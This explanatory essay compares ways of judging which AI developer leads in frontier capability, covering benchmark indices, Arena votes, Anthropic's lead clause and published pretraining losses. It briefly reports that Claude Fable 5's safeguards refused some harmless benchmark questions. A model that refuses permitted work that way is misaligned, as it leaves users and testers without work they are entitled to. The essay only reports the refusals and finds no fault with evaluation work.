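# How to judge which AI developer leads in frontier capabilities, and what vulnerability discoveries add

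## What it means for an AI developer to be ahead

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A handful of companies build them, and journalists, investors and officials regularly name one company as the leader, citing test scores, computing power, research staff or a striking public feat. Two such feats in 2026 were in computer security. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber in November each found serious software flaws, and many people took each result as a sign that the model's developer had pulled ahead.

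The companies themselves have not said what being ahead would consist of. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* pointed out in October 2026 that no laboratory had defined "winning" in a filing, and that a company can top a public test without having the most revenue or the widest distribution. Where capability is the subject, a lead is the distance between the most capable developer and the next. Even then, someone who calls a developer "ahead" may mean any of these:

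- It has the best released model, meaning the best one that outsiders can use, whether openly or through restricted access.
- It has the best model of any kind, including those that only its own staff can use.
- It will have the best model in a year.

### Released, unreleased and future models

The claim about released models is the easiest to check because outsiders can run the models and score them, though restricted access complicates this a little. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to the business news site PYMNTS, so a tester with an ordinary account cannot rank it. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in a similar way in the spring. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the industry, reported that only Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for general work and that outsiders could use it only for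 cybersecurity.

Developers keep other models in-house or release them late. During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and its best checkpoint may be well ahead of its best product. How far ahead depends partly on what the company chooses to hold back. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that by 30 November 2026 Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. From then on, Anthropic's place in a public ranking was weaker evidence of what the company actually had.

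A forecast about next year depends on how fast each developer is improving, because the company with the best released model in December could already be on course to lose first place, and a trailing company could be on course to take it. The evidence on Anthropic's pace is mixed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the pre-training of the company's next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) from November to January. He also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may be used to improve its successors. But The Straits Times noted that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found earlier in the month of the announcement that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

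### What the evidence consists of

Each signal bears on these claims differently. The most common is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores mostly cover released models, because independent testers can access those. Reports on a training run's progress are about unreleased models. A developer's current chips and researchers are weak evidence about its best model today, because it built that model with the resources it had some months ago. They are better evidence about next year's best model.

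A model also rarely takes a demanding test without a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and decides how many attempts it gets. Second Thoughts gives the examples of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which break a large project into a series of tasks that a model can handle. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so a result credited to the model may depend a good deal on the harness.

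A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone do what the software should forbid. For example, a programmer's mistake might let a stranger open a family's private online photo album in some unusual circumstance. If the company behind the software does not know about the flaw when somebody finds it, the flaw is a zero-day. An exploit is a working program or input that makes use of a flaw, and writing one is a separate task from finding the flaw. Each known flaw can have its own numbered entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue named Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

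A developer that announces a batch of zero-days has shown what one model, in one harness, did in one field. This is narrow evidence about general capability, but it can be informative about models that public rankings miss because few outsiders can test them.

### The developers, and who led in late November 2026

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, makes the Claude models, including the Opus, Fable and Mythos lines. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini and can use Google's very large stock of chips. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, makes Grok.

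The leading Chinese laboratories include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). They often publish their models' weights, the data that makes up a model, so that anyone can run the models. They work with far less money than OpenAI and Anthropic. In an overview introducing its data, the research organisation Epoch AI puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of those two companies' combined revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* also covers staff and computing power.

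In the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts described the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as too close to call. It said that Google could not keep pace and that Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general model. Six months later, the public rankings looked quite different.

| Ranking | Basis | First place | Best-known rival from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, November | Nine benchmarks | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), the previous leader |
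| Arena, overall, 23–29 November | Users' blind votes | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1527 ±10 | Muse Wonder (Meta), 1512 ±6 |
| Arena, front-end development, 23–29 November | Users' blind votes | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 1822 ±15 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1769 ±15 |

The top row shows a capability index, which summarizes each model's results on many benchmarks in one score. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the index, launched the current version on 27 October with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's best model at 50. PYMNTS reported that within about a month Google took first place and Anthropic then regained it.

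Arena instead rates models by the votes of people who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The Arena figures come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly round-up. It warns that the votes reflect users' preferences rather than an absolute test of ability, and it treats gaps within the margin of error as ties. Google's lead over Meta in the overall list only just counts as a tie, since the two ranges overlap by a single point. Anthropic's lead in front-end development (building the parts of a website or app that users see) is well outside the margin of error.

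OpenAI was one point from the top of the Artificial Analysis index in October, but a month later it had no model in Arena's overall top ten. These results can both be accurate, because the index tests agentic coding and science tasks, while Arena measures the preferences of ordinary users. Anyone who wants to name a single leader has to decide which matters more.

### Points, months and single fields

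A lead in points is the difference between two scores, and its meaning depends on the scale. If Arena's ratings follow the usual Elo formula from chess, Google's 15-point lead over Meta means that voters would prefer Google's model in about 52 of 100 comparisons. Anthropic's 53-point lead in front-end development would mean about 58 of 100. Both are real advantages for someone choosing a product, but they are much smaller than "first place" suggests.

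Early leads also change as votes come in. In mid-November, IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1838 in front-end development, 70 points above Gemini 4 Carbon, based on only 1,215 votes. Two weeks later, the gap had narrowed to 53 points.

The measured gap between models can also change because the index changes. When Artificial Analysis introduced the new version of its index, it announced that the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model had widened from 3 points to 12. The firm had just replaced or upgraded more than half of its tests, so much of the increase probably comes from the change in tests rather than from open models falling further behind.

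Measuring a lead in months avoids some of this. The lead is the time since the best model in the world first reached the follower's present score. Epoch AI did this for cybersecurity in October 2026 and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Converting points to months depends on how fast the top score is rising. A three-point gap is a three-month lead if the top score rises one point a month, but only a one-month lead if it rises three. The top score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 58 to 65 in about a month. If both figures belong to the same version of the index, the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in October was a lead of less than a week.

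Measuring a lead in months also has a weakness, because it shows how long the follower took to reach a point the leader had already passed, which may not indicate how long the follower would need to overtake. Second Thoughts reports a conventional estimate that Chinese models lag by three to six months, but estimates that the true figure is nearer eight, because those models do better on benchmarks than in use. The same essay suggests that Chinese developers draw heavily on American models, for instance to generate training data, and that their progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* similarly argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier itself.

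A developer can also lead in one field only. Suppose that developer A's best model scores 90 in mathematics and 70 in software engineering, and developer B's scores 80 and 84. A leads in mathematics by 10 points, and B leads in software engineering by 14. If the two fields count equally, B is ahead overall, 82 to 80. If mathematics gets 70 per cent of the weight, A is ahead, 84 to 81.2. The overall leader therefore depends on the weights. Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of its index each to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests, which is reasonable, but other weights are possible. A claim that a developer leads in finding vulnerabilities is also about one field, and it needs further evidence before it supports any conclusion about the developer's models in general.

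### Anthropic's lead clause

Anthropic has made one of its safety commitments depend on which developer is ahead. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026, and that an escape clause had always made it conditional. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

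Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps a narrower promise in an appendix on competitors. Its "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case, the company will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

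"Highly capable" describes a model that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. The working test was whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. "Significant lead" is not defined, either in points or in months. The clause also has little to do with the rankings above, because it concerns what Anthropic has or will shortly have, released or not, and what its rivals will have soon. Anthropic cannot see what its rivals are developing, and it acknowledges that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

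That uncertainty mostly favors not delaying, because the obligation to delay begins only with clear evidence that no competitor is close and lapses as soon as Anthropic stops believing in its lead. If the company overrates a rival, it loses a valid reason to wait, while underrating one means it holds back as a less careful developer overtakes it, which the February rewrite was meant to prevent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei gives his own reasons to care about the lead: a leading company can do more to move the rest of the industry towards safer practice, and being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

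Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the lead clause word for word. Under its new test, models are "highly capable" if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace for reasons that probably include automated research. METR's "nearly twice as fast" does not settle whether the second condition is met, because Anthropic specifies that a speed-up relative to a world without AI tools is not enough if the overall rate of progress stays constant.

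The company also says there that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. The delays of November 2026 seem to be such cases. Amodei said that Anthropic delayed training "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as calling the launch delays costly. If the lead clause ever comes into play, a rival's discovery of many zero-days would be poor evidence that the lead has gone unless someone could also show that the rival's model was close to automating research.

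## Benchmark scores and capability indices

Anthropic tied its promise to a "significant lead" but did not say how to measure one. Outsiders usually turn to a capability index, because any single benchmark covers only some of the models and stops distinguishing the best ones within months. The best-documented index is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains its method. Google DeepMind, one of the ranked developers, funded the paper, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. The funding seems a minor worry, because Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product and the code is public.

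### From many benchmarks to one score

Testers run different models on different benchmarks, and most combinations never get a result. Ho and colleagues had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which fill about a fifth of the possible table. A plain average would favor any model that had skipped the hard tests. The ECI avoids this by estimating how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. It borrows a formula from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers:

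$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $\text{score}(m,b)$ is the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$, between 0 and 1.
- $C_m$ is the model's capability. Epoch publishes this number as the model's ECI.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope: how sharply the expected score rises as capability passes the difficulty. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope.
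- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Epoch first collects scores, some from its own tests and some from leaderboards and developers' reports, and leaves out models with fewer than four scores. It then adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula's scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The 2025 paper did this by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses Bayesian statistics to produce a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the mean of that range as the model's ECI, with a 90% interval. The calculation doesn't use release dates, computing power or developers' names.

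The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. An ECI of 166 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

Epoch's published parameters are enough for a small example. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. Suppose that two invented models take both tests. Solving the formula for capability gives $C = D + \ln\!\big(p/(1-p)\big)/\alpha$, where $p$ is the score, so each result implies a capability:

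| Model | WeirdML score | Capability it implies | ARC-AGI score | Capability it implies | Best fit to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 149.9 | 72% | 149.9 | 149.9 |
| B | 49% | 144.9 | 60% | 147.3 | 147.0 |

Model A's results agree with each other, but model B's imply different capabilities. The capability that minimizes model B's squared error is 147.0, much nearer to the value implied by its ARC-AGI score than to the one implied by its WeirdML score. WeirdML is a shallow benchmark, meaning that models of quite different capability get similar scores, so its result is weaker evidence of model B's capability. At 147.0, model B should have scored 53% on WeirdML and 58% on ARC-AGI. It scored four percentage points lower on WeirdML and two higher on ARC-AGI, differences that statisticians call residuals.

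The real calculation is harder because the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are also unknown. It works when many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks. It works least well for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

### What a two-point lead amounts to

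In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. In other Epoch figures from that month, Astra scored 167 and Anthropic's newest model scored 165, also a two-point gap.

The rate for converting these points to months comes from Epoch AI, which drew a straight line through the models that set a new record after September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line rises 14 points a year, so a two-point lead is about 1.7 months (2 ÷ 14 × 12). The line for non-reasoning models rises only 6 points a year, and at that rate two points would be a four-month lead.

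The 1.7-month figure is an average, but the frontier moves in jumps. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, only days before Astra. No model in the index had reached 164 in July, so OpenAI was not already at that level 1.7 months before Anthropic, and its lead in calendar time was a matter of days.

Points on the index also correspond roughly to the length of tasks a model can do. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a five-point gain went with about a doubling of the "time horizon" that METR measures. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If that relationship still held in September, Astra's two points corresponded to tasks about a third longer.

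Whether Astra was really ahead depends on the error in the scores. Epoch's data from 1 September, just before the two new models were added, show roughly how large that error is. The months in the last column are calculated at the rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model in the index | ECI | 90% interval | Behind first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | – |
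| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.7 months |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 4.4 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 4.6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 5.2 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 5.4 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 6.3 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 6.3 months |

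The best models' scores could each be off by about three points in either direction, which is more than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra was still probably the more capable model. If the two new models' intervals were about that wide and their errors were independent, the chance that Astra was ahead was roughly three in four. The lead could have been anything from two months in Anthropic's favor to five and a half months in OpenAI's. Some of the error probably moves all the top models' scores up or down together, which would make the order a little more certain than this estimate.

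A narrow lead on Epoch AI's index has already reversed. In an earlier table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. Nine months later, in September 2026, after new results and a new calculation, GPT-5.2 was at 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1. The Pro version of GPT-5.2, which by then had its own score, was at 155.1.

Larger gaps are more reliable. Anthropic's interval in the table does not overlap Alibaba's and barely touches Moonshot's. The same earlier Epoch analysis found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. I would trust the order when the ECI gap is that large, though the exact number of months is less certain. Even a reliable order can change quickly. Google was more than four months behind in this table, but in the autumn Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial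 Analysis index.

### How often first place changes

In Epoch's table, a new model took first place 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader kept it for 48 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for the shortest time, 16 days in spring 2025, and OpenAI's o1 held it for the longest, three and a half months.

These counts make the race look more open than it was. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced its own model. The other nine moved the lead to another developer, about one every three months. OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the whole period, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 5%. Some of the changes are also too small to mean much, such as GPT-5 Pro overtaking GPT-5 by 0.3 points.

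Newly taking first place is therefore weak evidence that a developer will still be first in a year. A developer's record over many releases is better evidence because it does not depend on whose model came out most recently. By that measure, OpenAI had the strongest claim to the lead up to June 2026, though the index counts only models that outsiders had scored.

### Ahead in mathematics, behind in software engineering

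Rating each model with a single number works only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest, which is mostly true. Ho and colleagues found that their formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The exceptions vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than expected and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on tasks with images.

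Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for fields such as mathematics and programming. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates models' capabilities using only one field's benchmarks. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Because Epoch scales every field's scores to rise at the same pace, they cannot show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in programming.

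In September, Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date." That claim was wrong on Epoch's tests, though OpenAI may have had others in mind. The mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general index, so they probably account for at least part of Astra's overall lead. A version of the index with less mathematics and more programming could well have put Anthropic first.

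Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported that Anthropic's strength in programming held across most generations of Claude, and that the weakness in mathematics was shrinking. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score was within a point of the general score.

Epoch reached a similar result with a different method. It looked for the patterns that account for most of the differences between models' benchmark results. The strongest was general capability. The second set Claude models apart from the others, and Epoch named it "Claudiness". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a set of reading notes with the same title as the paper, describes Claudiness as good at code and bad at everything else. That is too harsh on recent Claude models, since much of the mathematics gap has closed. But a single score discards this second dimension, so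 two models with the same ECI can differ a good deal in what they are useful for.

Adding dimensions to a capability index also creates problems. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent rebuild, replaces the single score with four and adds groups of people as test-takers. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution that placed the human groups slightly differently, which moved some forecast dates by months or years. For ranking developers, a general score with a few field scores is probably a better compromise.

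The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) contains almost no security benchmarks, so Epoch built a separate cyber index. Epoch also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its field. A model that excels at finding security flaws could therefore rank anywhere on the general index.

### Another index with other leaders

Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra and Fable 5.1 equally, at 53, in the same month that Astra was two points ahead on the ECI. They also tied, at 62, on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents. By the end of September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was alone in first place. Claude Fable 5.2 was first in November, according to PYMNTS, and Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI second with GPT-6.2 Astra.

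New releases explain the changes from month to month, but in early September the indices disagreed about the same two models, partly because they use different tests and weights. Artificial Analysis fixes its four equal weights in advance. In the ECI, a benchmark's weight depends on its slope and on how close its difficulty is to a model's level, and fields with more benchmarks have more influence. The Decoder reported that version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index dropped AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. Its additions included GDPval-AA, which has practical tasks from 44 professions, and CritPt, which has research problems in physics. Astra's best field probably counts for less in this index than in Epoch's.

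The two organizations also reward different behavior. One of Artificial Analysis's tests, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions and penalizes a model for answering wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy it had measured, against 65.4% for Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 also declined less often. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered 72.6% wrongly, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives about 43 for both models, and Artificial Analysis rated them level on this test, whereas a benchmark that counted only correct answers would have shown progress. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol mainly by declining more often when it did not get a question right. It answered 51% of those questions wrongly, down from 92% for GPT-5.6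 Sol, and its accuracy rose by four points.

The ECI cannot include some of Artificial Analysis's tests. For example, AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, produces Elo ratings, but Epoch's formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests in a standard way, which makes its comparisons at any one moment more consistent. But it often replaces tests, which changes the scale. With version 4.0, the top score fell from 73 to 50 although no model had become worse. The ECI mixes sources of uneven quality, but its fixed anchors let readers compare models released years apart. I would use the ECI to measure a lead in months, but Artificial Analysis is more relevant to choosing a model for office work or programming.

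### Faults in the scores themselves

An index cannot be much better than the benchmark results that go into it, and these can mislead in several ways.

The choice of harness can change a score by more than the difference between two developers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results for Astra on the day of its release. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long history of moves. OpenAI used the higher figure in its announcement and declared the benchmark saturated. Both results are real, and a customer who has those features may care more about the 99.9%. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure for comparing developers, because nobody knows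 how much a rival's model would gain from a harness made to suit it. The ECI has a milder form of this problem, since many of the results it takes from outside sources were produced with different harnesses.

A developer's safety measures can also change what testers are measuring. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards blocked some harmless test questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says testers could either count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis fell back on the older model for roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. The resulting score is a fair measure of the product customers could use, but it is probably a little low as a measure of what Anthropic had built.

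Saturation follows from the S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and difficulty of 145.4, a model at 164 should score 98.0% and a model at 166 should score 98.7%, so a two-point lead barely shows in their scores. If the difficulty were 165, the same models would score 45% and 55%. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply but only over a narrow range, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range but give noisier results.

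A hard benchmark can quickly become too easy to distinguish the leading models. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 was still scoring below 10% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75% and Fable 5 reached 88%. OpenAI reported 98% for Astra in September. The tier has 43 problems, so a score of 98% leaves only one more for a later model to solve.

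Some benchmark problems contain errors. When Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models most often failed in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. They make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote only correct code might still have scored only around 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can raise their scores above that level. Near the top of such a benchmark, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization rather than greater capability.

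Developers also choose which of their own results to publish, and Epoch acknowledges that this could bias the ECI. Epoch runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favorable. These sources do not help if a developer has trained its model to do well on well-known benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that this is more common among developers of open-weight models, in which case those models are further behind than their scores suggest. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the ECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

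On leaderboards that rely on users' votes, a developer can test several private versions of a model and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, luck would make the highest score about 10 points too high on average, assuming a 95% margin of error of ±10 points for each version. For comparison, Google's lead over Meta at the top of Arena in late November 2026 was 15 points. New votes on the public version would gradually remove this error.

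METR's time horizons rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete, a scale that keeps its meaning as new models arrive, but METR is short of tasks that are long enough. In spring 2026 it put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks cannot give reliable figures above 16 hours. If two developers both have models beyond that point, METR's chart cannot show which is ahead.

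## Pretraining loss and unreleased models

METR's tasks are too short to separate the best models, and the capability indices mostly cover models that outsiders can run. Pretraining loss has neither limitation. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and developers often have it months before the public can use the finished model. OpenAI and Anthropic kept these figures secret until November 2026.

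### How well a model predicts text

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good answers and teaches it to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant.

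To test the first stage, the developer takes text that it kept out of the training data and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average loss per token is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

- $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text.
- $p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to token $x_i$ after seeing all the tokens before it.
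- $L$ is the average loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Lower is better.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, so the average loss is 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had slightly more than two equally likely tokens to choose from. The formula $e^{-L}$ converts the average loss $L$ back into a typical probability for the right token, here 46%.

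### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The test text was a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times. Pachocki says he chose it because OpenAI relies on these figures most, and concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

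The table uses his rounded figures for the two oldest models and more precise ones from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply. The last column shows scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Anthropic's internal ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | – |
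| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | – |

Pachocki connects these levels with new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results. He expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

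OpenAI could reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months at the faster rate, or in almost a year and a half at the slower one.

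Pachocki wants all developers to report such a measure, partly because benchmarks go out of date within a few years, while he expects loss to stay informative even if AI takes over much of the research. His other reason is that he wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none will cross until they can monitor their models better. PYMNTS pointed out that he proposed no figure for the first limit and no date.

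### Why two developers' figures do not compare

Loss per token depends on the developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two developers' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first developer's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 200, the losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. That difference is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, although neither model is better than the other.

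Dividing by bytes solves this problem, because the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If the passage has 1,000 bytes, both models have a loss of 0.2 per byte. Both developers would also need to use the same text, since some texts are much easier to predict than others.

Microsoft has already made one such comparison. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of progress, MAI-2 Base is about four and a half months behind GPT-6.2 Astra in pretraining. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called this a special case in remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. He said other developers might have to report loss per byte and use other test texts.

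Loss on a common text, measured in a common unit, would still depend on the mix of training data. A model trained mostly on code will do well on a test of code, even if it is worse at predicting legal or medical writing. Testing several kinds of text would help, but someone would have to decide how much each should count.

Contamination is harder to rule out. A model that has seen the test text, or a close copy, can partly recall it instead of predicting it. OpenAI's code is private, so rivals are unlikely to have trained on it. But if OpenAI trained its models on other parts of the same codebase, those models would have an advantage on this test. If the test used public text instead, any developer may have trained on it.

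Pachocki concedes that developers use different test texts and training data, but says they could find measures that transfer between companies if they were open enough. I think they could realistically agree on a unit and a test text, but differences in training data would be harder to handle because developers guard that data closely.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with the company's own losses, which fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an unreleased model. These are far lower than OpenAI's, but Kaplan warned that each company used its own data and units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their values.

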